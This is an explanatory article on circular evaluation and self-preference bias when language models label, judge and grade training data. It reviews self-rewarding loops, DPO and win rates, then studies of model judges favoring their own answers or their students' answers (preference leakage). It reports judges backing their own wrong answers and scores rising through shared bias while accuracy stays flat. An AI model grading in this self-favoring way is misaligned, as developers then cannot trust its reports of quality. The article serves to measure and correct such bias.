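# Self-preference bias and circular evaluation when models are trained on their own labels

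## What is circular evaluation, and how does it arise when models label their own training data?

Circular evaluation means measuring an AI system's improvement with a grader that shares the errors of the judge that guided its training. The grader gives high scores to mistakes the system learned from that judge, so the score can rise while the system gets no better. The problem has grown as developers have let language models write and grade the examples that other language models learn from.

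A developer usually trains a language model in two phases. The first uses an enormous body of text to produce a program that can continue any passage. The second turns that program into an assistant, using a much smaller set of example answers, or of answer pairs with a label for the better one. People once supplied nearly all of those examples and labels, but a model can now do much of the work. Researchers call a model that scores or ranks answers a model judge. Price is one reason for the change. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the second phase, Lambert (2025) estimates that a single comparison costs roughly a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a leading model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in January 2026 that Claude produces several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses, which can be used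 to train future Claude versions.

### One round of iterated labeling

In iterated labeling, a model labels or ranks data, the developer trains a model on the result, and the new model labels the next batch. Suppose a shop wants a model to answer its customers' emails. A customer asks whether she can return headphones she bought 40 days ago, and the shop's limit is 30 days. The model writes several replies, which differ because it picks each word partly at random from likely candidates. A model judge scores or ranks the replies. The developer trains the model on the top-rated replies, and the new model repeats the process with new emails.

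In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran this loop with one model as both writer and judge. The model sampled four answers to each prompt, then graded each answer three times from 0 to 5, following a written instruction. The three grades were averaged to reduce randomness. The best and worst answers became a training pair unless their scores tied. The first such pass yielded about 4,000 pairs, and the second, with the newly trained model as writer and judge, yielded about 7,000.

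Under the grading instruction, an answer earns points for being relevant, covering the question, being useful, being well organized and written from an AI assistant's perspective, and being engaging and reflecting expert knowledge. None of these points explicitly requires the answer to be true, though a judge may well consider truth under a criterion like usefulness.

Developers have two common ways to train on the outcome. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model only the accepted answers and adjusts it until it gives them a higher probability, word by word. The rejected answers go in the bin. Lambert reports that successful versions of this method sampled 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, which gives the judge something to choose from. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the rejected answer as well. It adjusts the model so as to lower the following quantity, the loss, averaged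 over all pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_a the accepted answer and y_r the rejected one. An answer's probability is π under the model being trained and π_ref under a frozen earlier copy. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. Each logarithm inside the brackets measures how much training has raised or lowered one answer's probability, so the loss falls as the accepted answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

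The formula depends on truth only through the judge's choice of which answer to label y_a. If the two labels are swapped, training pushes the model in the opposite direction. In its ordinary form, the method also ignores how strongly the judge preferred one answer, so a near tie counts as much as a pair in which one answer was plainly worse.

### Scores, comparisons and win rates

Judges evaluate answers in two main ways. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates one answer by itself, say 4 out of 5. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same prompt and names the better one or declares a tie. A judge may decisively pick a winner in a pairwise comparison even though its separate scores for the two answers barely differ, which *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calls the pairwise–pointwise gap. A model judge may also favor an answer because of its position, so evaluators often run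 each comparison in both orders and combine the results, as *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) explains.

In pairwise comparisons, a model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the grader prefers the model's answer to an opponent's. If the shop's new model wins on 50 of 100 emails against the old one, loses on 20 and ties on 30, its win rate is 50 percent, or 65 percent if the shop counts a tie as half a win. The win rate depends on the opponent and the grader, and a higher one means better replies only to the extent that the grader's preferences match what customers need.

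### Who writes, who judges, who learns, who checks

Every version of the loop has four roles. The answer generator writes the candidate answers. The training judge scores or ranks them, which determines what the next model learns from. The trained model is the result of that training. The audit grader scores the trained model afterwards and has no part in training or selection. It may be a person, another model, an answer key or a test that runs the model's code.

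In self-training, a model learns from its own answers and its own judgments of them. In distillation, a student model, usually smaller, learns from the output of a stronger teacher. The teacher acts as judge in the sense that the student copies its output. With an outside judge, the model writes its own answers, but a separate model picks the best ones.

| Type of training | Answer generator | Training judge | Trained model | Circular if the grader is |
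|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | the current model | the current model | its successor | the current model or its successor |
| Distillation | the teacher | the teacher | the student | the teacher |
| Outside judge | the current model | a separate model | its successor | that separate model |

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that many self-training methods still rely on people for their starting examples, prompts or judging format. Yuan and colleagues began with 3,200 human-written example answers, had a separate, fixed model write the new prompts, and used Claude 2 to decide when to stop each training run. GPT-4 then compared the finished models. GPT-4 could count as an audit grader here, but Claude 2 could not because it had already helped choose which version to keep.

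### How the circle closes

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), a paper about search engines, describes circularity as the evaluator's signal leaking into the system under evaluation. Its plainest example doesn't involve a language model. If someone declares the ten documents that a standard search formula ranks highest to be the relevant ones, then tests the formula against that list, it gets a perfect score that nobody would believe. A developer whose model judge first picks the training answers and later grades the trained model is in a similar position, although the overlap is only partial and harder to see.

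Circular evaluation can arise unintentionally. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) warns that circular judgments can come from incidental exposure, when the system that writes the text and the system that grades it happen to use the same underlying model or similar prompts. A team that trains on somebody else's dataset may not know which model labeled it, so Dietz and colleagues ask anyone who releases training data to document how much language models contributed to it.

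In the shop example, suppose the judge gives higher scores to replies that open with an apology and close with an offer of further help. One draft to the headphone customer is curt but correctly states that the 30 days have passed. Another apologizes for the trouble but wrongly tells her to send the headphones back for a refund. The judge scores the second draft higher, and the model trains on it. After a few rounds, nearly every reply opens with an apology. The shop then tests the model on 500 new emails not used in training and has the same judge score the replies. The average score rises from 3.4 to 4.3 out of 5, but the share of replies that state the shop's policy correctly stays at 80 percent.

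The shop's care with its test emails gave it only one of the two kinds of independence that *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes. Test items are independent if nobody used them to train the model or to choose its version or settings. The grader is independent if it does not share the training judge's systematic errors. A held-out benchmark, which is a test the developer kept aside, has independent items by construction, but it lacks an independent grader if the training judge scores it.

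Testing on new emails prevents the model from scoring well by memorizing the old ones, but it doesn't correct for a habit like the apology, which also appears in the new replies and which the judge still rewards. The opposite failure is also possible. If the shop had checked replies to the training emails against its written return policy, the grader would have been sound but the test items worthless, because the model could have memorized those answers.

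Using a judge model from another company does not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues note that judges from different model families can share a bias, and a preference for apologies could easily be one such bias.

### Three sources of a rising score

Chen and colleagues break a judge's score into parts:

score = true quality + systematic bias + random noise

Developers want the first term to rise, which happens when the model states the policy correctly more often and the judge scores it higher for that. In the shop example, the second term rose because the model learned to write what its judge scores highly. Self-preference bias, a model's tendency to rate its own output above what the quality warrants, needs particular attention when a model judges its own text. The third term matters when a developer scores many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score, because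 the developer is then partly selecting for luck.

Averaging three grades, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces the noise, and a fresh set of test items removes the advantage of a version that scored well by luck. Neither removes a bias that recurs in every grade. Lambert's rule of thumb for preference data is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. If he is right, collecting more labels to narrow the error bars helps least when the judge is a model. With a million graded emails, the shop would know its judge's average grade to three decimals but still not know how many customers got the right answer.

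The formula also assumes that the judge stays the same, but in self-training it usually changes. The model produced by the first round judges the second, so a score of 4 out of 5 may not mean what it meant before. Chen and colleagues call this criterion drift. Scores can therefore rise across rounds solely because the judge's standard has changed.

### Self-correction and shared drift

Iterated labeling can still improve a model if the judge picks right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose the model has written one right reply and one wrong reply to each of a set of emails. If the judge picks the right reply eight times in ten, the accepted replies are more accurate than the drafts they came from, and training on them should move the model toward right answers, even though no person corrected the judge's mistakes. If it picks the right reply five times in ten, the labels don't improve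 accuracy, and training changes only the tone. If it picks the right reply three times in ten, training moves the model toward wrong answers. The average score the judge gives can rise in all three cases.

To tell self-correction from shared drift, a developer needs a gold set, which is a set of items that have trusted labels and are kept out of training and selection. The labels can come from experts, an answer key or executed tests. In self-correction, error against the gold set falls over rounds of iterated labeling. (Researchers also use the term for a model revising a single answer before giving it, which does not change the model itself.) In shared drift, the labeler, trained model and evaluator change together, so they agree more while accuracy against the gold set does not rise.

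Agreement is easy to measure, but it is a poor substitute for a gold set because it rises under both self-correction and shared drift. In the shop, the model that trained on warm, wrong refund replies becomes the judge of the next round. Training has made it more likely to write such replies, and it may well score them higher too. If the shop then updates its evaluator with recent replies that scored well, the evaluator picks up the same tendency. Dietz and colleagues describe this recursion for search engines, where the output of systems trained on a model's labels is used to fine-tune the next evaluator. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers have begun to improve evaluators with the same loops that those evaluators supervise.

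Dietz and colleagues propose measuring performance on one fixed set of human-labeled items across the rounds of training. They treat a consistent decline in agreement with the human labels as the onset of collapse, in which models degrade from training on model output. Shared drift can occur without that decline. For example, its definition is met if the labeler, model and evaluator agree more with every round while accuracy on the human-labeled set stays at 80 percent.

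## Do language model judges favor their own answers once quality is accounted for?

Suppose the shop's model compares its own email replies with a competitor's and picks its own 70 percent of the time. The cause could be self-preference bias, or the model's replies could be better. If experts who know the return policy also pick the model's replies 70 percent of the time, the overall rate shows no sign of bias. If the experts pick them only 60 percent of the time, the model picks its own replies 10 percentage points more often than their quality justifies.

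Early studies couldn't separate bias from real differences in quality. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called a model's tendency to favor its own answers self-enhancement bias. They saw signs of it when they compared models' votes with people's, but considered their data too limited for a conclusion. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested how well models could recognize their own news summaries and how often they preferred them. When they fine-tuned models to recognize their own text, the preference grew roughly in line with the recognition, which suggested that a model favors its own text partly because it can identify it.

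A news summary has no answer key, though, so a model that prefers its own summaries may just have written good ones. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) also pointed out in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that the summary experiment lacked a comparison with human evaluators.

### Questions with checkable answers

One way to account for quality is to use questions whose answers a computer can check. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) did this with eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, ranging in size from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models on 500 math problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (from MMLU) and a set of short programming tasks (MBPP+). The judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

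The informative comparisons are those in which exactly one of the two answers is right. In these, a judge's vote for its own answer is legitimate if that answer is right and harmful if it is wrong.

Models that answered more accurately also tended to judge more accurately, with correlations ranging from 0.71 on MMLU to 0.90 on the programming tasks. When Qwen2.5-72B, the largest judge, voted for its own math answer in these comparisons, that answer was right 97 percent of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still voted for its own 86 percent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, did so 30 percent of the time.

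The 97 and 86 figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose the judge's own answer is right on 95 of 100 disputed problems, and it votes for itself on 90 of those 95 and on 4 of the other 5. Then 90 of its 94 votes for itself, or 96 percent, are correct, even though it voted for itself on 80 percent of the problems it got wrong.

The 86 percent is also shaky because the judge made so few mistakes. It is an average over seven opponents, and the rate was exactly 100 percent against five of them, which can easily happen with only a handful of cases. On MMLU the same judge's rate was 73.5 percent, compared with 48.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, so the gap between strong and weak judges doesn't depend on the math problems alone. Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that most self-preference in capable models is legitimate, but that these models favor their own answers more strongly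 on the few questions they get wrong.

### Open-ended answers

Many of the tasks people give models have no answer key. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the answer key with the majority vote of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They call this vote the gold judgment, although it comes from models and so falls short of a gold set with trusted labels. Their DBG score is the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them.

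In one of their comparisons, subtracting the panel's score reversed the apparent bias. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B on 52.3 percent of prompts. When the Llama model judged the same answers, it preferred Qwen's on 50.0 percent, so Qwen seemed to be favoring itself. But the panel preferred Qwen's answers on 54.5 percent. By that standard, Qwen had slightly underrated its own answers, and its DBG score was −2.2 points.

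The score rests on a simple model of a vote. Let δ be the difference in quality between the judge's answer and the other answer, and let b be the judge's bias toward its own. With σ as the same function as in the DPO loss, the judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), while an unbiased judge would do so with probability σ(δ). The score is the average difference:

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

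A bias of 0.4 raises the win rate in an even contest (δ = 0) from 50 to about 60 percent, for a score of 10 points. With a large quality gap (δ = 3), the same bias raises the win rate only from 95 to 97 percent. Two judges with equal bias can therefore get quite different scores if one faces weaker opponents.

The panel is also an imperfect measure of quality. It agreed with human judges on 74 of 100 prompts, and the stronger model's win rate was 66 percent with the panel and 63 percent with the human judges. A DBG score of two or three points is no larger than that three-point difference.

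Bigger models looked fairer by DBG score. Against the same opponent, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B only 2.1. But a very weak judge can get a high score by guessing. A judge that votes at random picks its own answers 50 percent of the time, so if the panel prefers those answers 8 percent of the time, the judge scores 42 points without favoring itself. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the finding on checkable questions, where stronger judges voted for their own mistakes more often.

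Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests from AlpacaEval. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each model then judged the pairs that included its own answer twice, with the order swapped. A vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer both times. The researchers subtracted a baseline from the share of these votes. The baseline was how often the model chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

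Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat firmly chose its own answer in 74.1 percent of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4 percent, for a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3 percent, against a baseline of 42.2 percent, for a bias of −22.9 points. Seventeen of the twenty models had a bias significantly different from zero, eight in favor of their own answers and nine against. Skill at judging did not predict fairness. Of the thirteen models that could reliably tell a much better answer from a worse one, six favored their own answers by more than 8 points, four disfavored them by more than 8, and three fell in between.

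These figures cover newer models than the other experiments do, but they depend on the paired answers being equal in quality. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they graded the same answer, which is more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Many of the pairs may therefore differ in quality.

The baseline corrects for a judge whose vote depends on the order of the answers, but it doesn't remove general preferences for length or style, though Yang and colleagues intend it to. By their formula, each pair of other models' answers counts twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the baseline always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge keeps its vote when the order changes. It therefore can't correct for a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them. LongCat's 30.7 points could reflect a preference for its own text or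 for features that its text has.

### Swapping in another model's mistake

A model that got a question wrong may vote for its own answer because it can't identify the right one, in which case it would vote just as readily for another model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this possibility.

They begin by splitting the bias into parts. Let SP be the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer, and let Acc be the share of comparisons in which that answer really is the better one. The bias is SP − Acc. LSP, for legitimate self-preference, is the average probability of a vote for itself when its answer is better. ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, is the same average when its answer is worse. The overall average combines the two kinds of comparison in proportion to how often each occurs:

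$$\text{SP} = \text{Acc}\cdot\text{LSP} + (1-\text{Acc})\cdot\text{ILSP}$$

Subtracting Acc from both sides and collecting terms gives

$$\text{Bias} = (1-\text{Acc})\cdot\text{ILSP} - \text{Acc}\cdot(1-\text{LSP})$$

The left-hand product is the credit the judge gives its worse answers, and the right-hand product is the credit it fails to give its better ones. In the shop, experts prefer the model's replies 60 percent of the time, so Acc is 0.6. Suppose the judge votes for its own reply with an average probability of 0.9 when that reply is better (LSP) and 0.4 when it is worse (ILSP). The unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the missing credit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Subtracting the second from the first gives a bias of 0.10, the same as the gap between the judge's 70 percent and the experts' 60 percent.

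The total can hide self-preference or show it where there is none. If LSP fell to about 0.73, the withheld credit would rise to 0.16 and the total would be zero, although the judge would still back its inferior replies 40 percent of the time. A judge that votes at random has an ILSP and an LSP of 0.5, so if its answers are better in only 30 percent of comparisons, the formula gives it a bias of 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on ILSP and ask how much of it depends on who wrote the answer.

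Their control keeps the question and the better answer fixed and replaces the judge's losing answer with a losing answer from another model. The excess is the difference between the two votes:

$$\Delta = s(\text{judge's own losing answer}) - s(\text{another model's losing answer})$$

Here s is the probability that the judge votes for the losing answer. Suppose the shop's judge gives 40 percent to its own reply, which wrongly promises a refund, when the competitor's reply states the policy correctly. The shop then replaces that reply with a third model's reply that makes the same false promise, and the judge gives it 36 percent. So only 4 of the 40 points depend on authorship. Where several other models also lost on a question, the researchers averaged over them. They then tested whether the average excess across all such questions was above zero.

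They repeated four earlier experiments with this control, including the ones on checkable answers, gold judgments and news summaries. The work covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the original methods had measured, and the other 10.4 percent exceeded the control. The abstract can be misread as saying that 89.6 percent survived the control, but the body and conclusion make clear that this is the share the control explains. About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. The abstract gives the figure as 51 percent of "examples", which fits the results table if an example means one judge on one dataset, since 28 of the table's 54 rows pass the usual threshold.

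Llama-3.2-3B voted for its own wrong answers on MATH500 30.6 percent of the time. After the control, its excess was −5.1 points, meaning it backed other models' wrong answers slightly more often than its own, so the raw rate alone would have wrongly suggested a clear bias. Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers on MMLU 65.4 percent of the time, and 23.3 points of that remained after the control. An excess that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

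The bias that remains after accounting for quality varies by task. It was significant for all six judge-and-dataset combinations in translation and truthfulness, for seven of eleven judges each on MMLU and the programming tasks, and for two of eleven on MATH500. In news summarization, none of the four combinations showed any excess self-preference.

The control also helps settle whether larger judges are fairer. Roytburg and colleagues reused the AlpacaEval answers and gold labels that Chen, Wang and colleagues released. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 judges whose answers lost to those of Llama-3.1-70B.

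| Judge's size (billion parameters) | Vote for its own losing answer | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 35.8% | 3.3 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge voted almost exactly at random, whoever had written the answer, so its DBG score of 41.7 probably reflects guessing. Larger judges in this family vote for their own losing answers less often, but a larger share of those errors depends on who wrote the answer and looks like real self-preference.

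The design is weakest in how it matches the two losing answers, because both lost to the same opponent but one may have lost by much more. Roytburg and colleagues checked this in several ways. A judge's overall win rate correlated at 0.85 with the win rates of the models that stood in for it, so the stand-ins were mostly about as strong as the judge. The results held when they used only stand-ins that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, and when they left out stand-ins from the judge's own model family. On open-ended tasks, the labels for better and worse still came from other models, and the researchers caution that the remaining excess might have another experimental cause.

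The raw rate still matters to a developer who trains on the judge's votes. A judge that backs its own wrong answers 65 percent of the time mislabels those pairs whether it is guessing or favoring itself. The excess matters for choosing a remedy, because hiding or disguising authorship can reduce only the part that depends on authorship. It won't make a judge better at evaluating answers to a question it can't answer itself.

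### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they worked through the question first, as would be expected if guessing causes most of these errors. When Qwen2.5-7B gave only a verdict, it voted for its own wrong math answer in 56.9 percent of cases. When it first wrote out its reasoning (a chain of thought), the rate fell to 19.3 percent. A related model trained to produce much longer reasoning had a rate of 17.0 percent, although it was judging its own answers, which contained different mistakes. The reductions on MMLU were often smaller. For example, Llama-3.3-70B's rate fell from 73.4 to 68.5 percent with a chain of thought.

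Roytburg and colleagues ran five of the same judges with a chain of thought and their swap control. Their results conflict with those of Chen, Wei and colleagues, who report a fall from 59.5 to 27.0 percent for Qwen2.5-14B on MATH500. For the same judge and benchmark, Roytburg and colleagues report a rise from 35.7 to 45.9 percent, and the excess over the control rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points. The excess on MATH500 rose for three of the five judges.

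On MMLU, four of the five judges voted for their own wrong answers more often after reasoning, but the excess fell in all five. These judges backed more wrong answers, but who wrote an answer affected their votes less.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in measurement. Chen, Wei and colleagues counted final verdicts and allowed ties, while Roytburg and colleagues averaged the probabilities behind the votes. The number of examples also changed between their two runs, from 28 without reasoning to 122 with it for Qwen2.5-14B on MATH500, so any comparison between them is rough.

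Yang and colleagues also found that chain-of-thought reasoning sometimes made self-preference slightly worse. A stricter format worked better. The judge chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on most of these criteria won. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5 percent across four strongly biased models. Reasoning may well help a judge on problems it can solve with more effort, but the evidence is too mixed to conclude that it reduces self-preference in general.

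### Recognition, familiarity, style or uncertainty?

Uncertainty has the strongest support as an explanation for most of the measured effect, because the swap control tests it directly. Roytburg and colleagues add a second argument based on entropy, a measure of how undecided a vote is. If p is the probability of a vote for the losing answer, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

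Entropy equals 1 for an even split and 0 for a certain vote. On questions the judges got wrong, the entropy of votes on their own answers correlated at 0.85 with the entropy of votes on other models' wrong answers. The researchers infer that authorship doesn't affect how confident a judge is. This argument is weaker than the swap control, because entropy ignores the direction of a vote. A judge that votes for its own wrong answer with probability 70 percent and for another model's wrong answer with probability 30 percent favors itself, but the entropy is about 0.88 in both cases.

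The theory that models favor their own text because they recognize it has lost some of its original support. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summarization test with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both models backed their own losing summaries less often than other models' losing summaries, by 18 to 23 points. This doesn't prove that the two models undervalue their own work, because the stand-ins for GPT-4 included later models such as DeepSeek-V3, whose losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's. But it leaves little sign of self-preference in the test that first supported the theory. The new test covered only the ordinary models, so it doesn't address the fine-tuning result. Training a model to recognize its own text may increase its self-preference even if ordinary judges seldom rely on recognition.

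Wataoka and colleagues propose that judges favor familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of n words, where p_i is the probability the model gives to the i-th word after reading everything before it,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

If a model gives each word in a text a probability of one quarter, the text's perplexity is 4. A model writes by choosing words to which it gives a high probability, so its own text tends to have low perplexity under that model.

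One study used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 94.5 percent of cases. When people preferred the other answer, it agreed in only 42.5 percent. This difference of 52 points was the largest among the eight judges tested, but human error may account for some of it. People preferred GPT-4's answer 1,960 times and the other answer 278 times. If they had picked the wrong answer in just 5 percent of the comparisons where GPT-4's answer was better, those errors would make up about 100 of the 278, and GPT-4 would have been right to disagree in those cases.

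Wataoka and colleagues tested the familiarity theory on judges other than GPT-4, because OpenAI doesn't release the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity for that model. They grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and recorded how often each judge and the human voters preferred a given answer. Four of six open models favored the low-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six also treated their own text and other models' text about the same. In later runs, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models again responded to perplexity more strongly than people did.

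This is the best available evidence that familiarity matters apart from authorship, but it is a correlation, so something else that goes along with predictable text could be responsible. It also excludes the judge with by far the largest bias, and the six open models are old and weak by current standards.

Familiarity is also consistent with the swap control. A judge's own wrong answer is usually more predictable to it than another model's, so a preference for familiar text would produce an excess in favor of its own answers even if the judge could not recognize them.

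Rewriting answers in a different style reduces the bias but doesn't show what causes it. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same attractive or humorous style. The DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B (the version without assistant training) fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points with the attractive style, and that of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.4 to 5.9 with the humorous style. But rewriting an answer changes its style and also makes it less predictable to the model that wrote it and harder for that model to recognize. Any of these changes could have lowered the scores.

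For iterated labeling, it matters whether a judge favors its own answers because it recognizes them or because their wording is predictable to it. In self-training, one model writes all the candidate answers to a prompt, so a judge that simply favored its own work would have no reason to prefer any of them. A judge that favors predictable text would tend to pick the draft most typical of its own writing. It should also favor answers from another model that has learned to write the way it does.

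## Does a judge also favor models trained on its outputs or built by the same developer?

A model trained on another model's answers also picks up that model's writing style. Suppose the shop trains a small model on email replies that GPT-4o wrote, then asks GPT-4o to compare the small model's replies with a competitor's. GPT-4o may favor the small model because its replies read like GPT-4o's own. This isn't self-preference in the strict sense, since GPT-4o wrote neither reply. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this bias its name. It occurs when a judge overrates a student model because the judge, or a related model, wrote the student's training data.

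### Three teachers grade each other's students

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. They used the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B as students, because assistant training might already have included another model's output.

Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of each student on each teacher's answers, which gave three versions of Mistral and three of Qwen. They compared versions of the same student, such as the Mistral trained on GPT-4o's answers and the Mistral trained on Gemini's. Apart from chance, these versions differ only in which teacher wrote their training answers. The test used 500 difficult questions from Arena-Hard and 805 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0.

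The preference leakage score compares how two judges rate the same students. Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i. The average of the two judges' win rates for that student is

$$\text{AVG}(i,j) = \frac{\text{WR}(i,i) + \text{WR}(i,j)}{2}$$

and the score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\text{WR}(i,i) - \text{AVG}(i,j)}{\text{AVG}(i,j)} + \frac{\text{WR}(j,j) - \text{AVG}(j,i)}{\text{AVG}(j,i)}\right]$$

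Suppose each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60 percent and the other student 40 percent. Each student then averages 50 percent across the two judges. The 60 percent from its own teacher is a fifth higher than that average, so both fractions equal 0.2 and the score is 20 percent. When the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score equals the gap in percentage points between the two judges' win rates for the same student.

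AlpacaEval was used to compare two Mistral models, one trained on GPT-4o's outputs and the other on Gemini's. The winner depended on the judge: the GPT-4o-trained model had a win rate of 55.1 percent when GPT-4o judged and 36.8 percent when Gemini judged. The preference leakage score, which measures how much the two judges favor the models trained on their own outputs, was 18.4 percent.

The answers stay the same while the judge changes, so a real difference in quality mostly cancels out. But the score isn't checked against any ground truth about which student is better, so it can't separate one judge's bias from the other's. For example, if people would have preferred GPT-4o's student 55 percent of the time, GPT-4o judged fairly and Gemini's bias accounts for the whole gap.

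### Which pairs show the effect

Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth teacher and judge. The table gives the average score over the two sets of questions.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
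| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The largest scores all involve Gemini, but the pair of GPT-4o and Claude also shows a clear effect. The pair of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 shows none, and a significance test on the Arena-Hard questions supports this. This doesn't prove that those two judges are fair, because their students may write too similarly, or the judges' preferences may be too similar, for either judge to favor its own student.

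To find out which judges were responsible, three people compared the students' answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions. Compared with the majority vote of these three people, Gemini favored its students most, GPT-4o less and Llama 3.3 least. But with only 100 questions, a win rate has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

The scores barely changed when the researchers repeated the Mistral experiment three times. Rewording the judges' instructions had a larger effect, raising the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7 to 38.7 percent. A difference of a few points between two conditions is therefore weak evidence.

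### How close the judge and teacher must be

To save money, the researchers ran their follow-up experiments only on the Mistral models trained on outputs from GPT-4o and Gemini, one of the pairs with the strongest effect.

| Relation between the judge and the author of the training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The author learned from the judge's answers (same prompts) | 19.3% |
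| The author learned from the judge's answers (different prompts) | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second and third rows test what Li and colleagues call inheritance. A Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's outputs wrote the training answers for a new Mistral, which GPT-4o then judged. Most of the bias remained, even though the new Mistral had not been trained on any text from GPT-4o itself. Using different prompts for the extra step didn't weaken it. In iterated labeling, a model can therefore pick up a judge's traits through an intermediate model, and a developer who checks only the most recent source of the training data would miss the connection.

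In the same-series test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the different-series test, the judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The score fell sharply, to 2.8 percent, but those judges are also older and weaker. A judge that guesses more gives both students win rates closer to 50 percent, which lowers the score even if its biases are the same. The 2.8 percent may therefore understate the bias across series within a family.

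### Copying answers and learning from labels

Li and colleagues tested the case in which the judge only picks the better training answers rather than writes them. They first fine-tuned Mistral on examples written by people. GPT-4o and Gemini then each chose the better of two responses to each prompt, and the researchers used DPO to train one copy of the model on each judge's choices. The average score was 5.2 percent, compared with 23.6 percent for fine-tuning on the judges' own answers.

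In-context learning, which involves no training, showed no sign of leakage. The model saw four of a teacher's example answers before each question, and the score was −2.7 percent.

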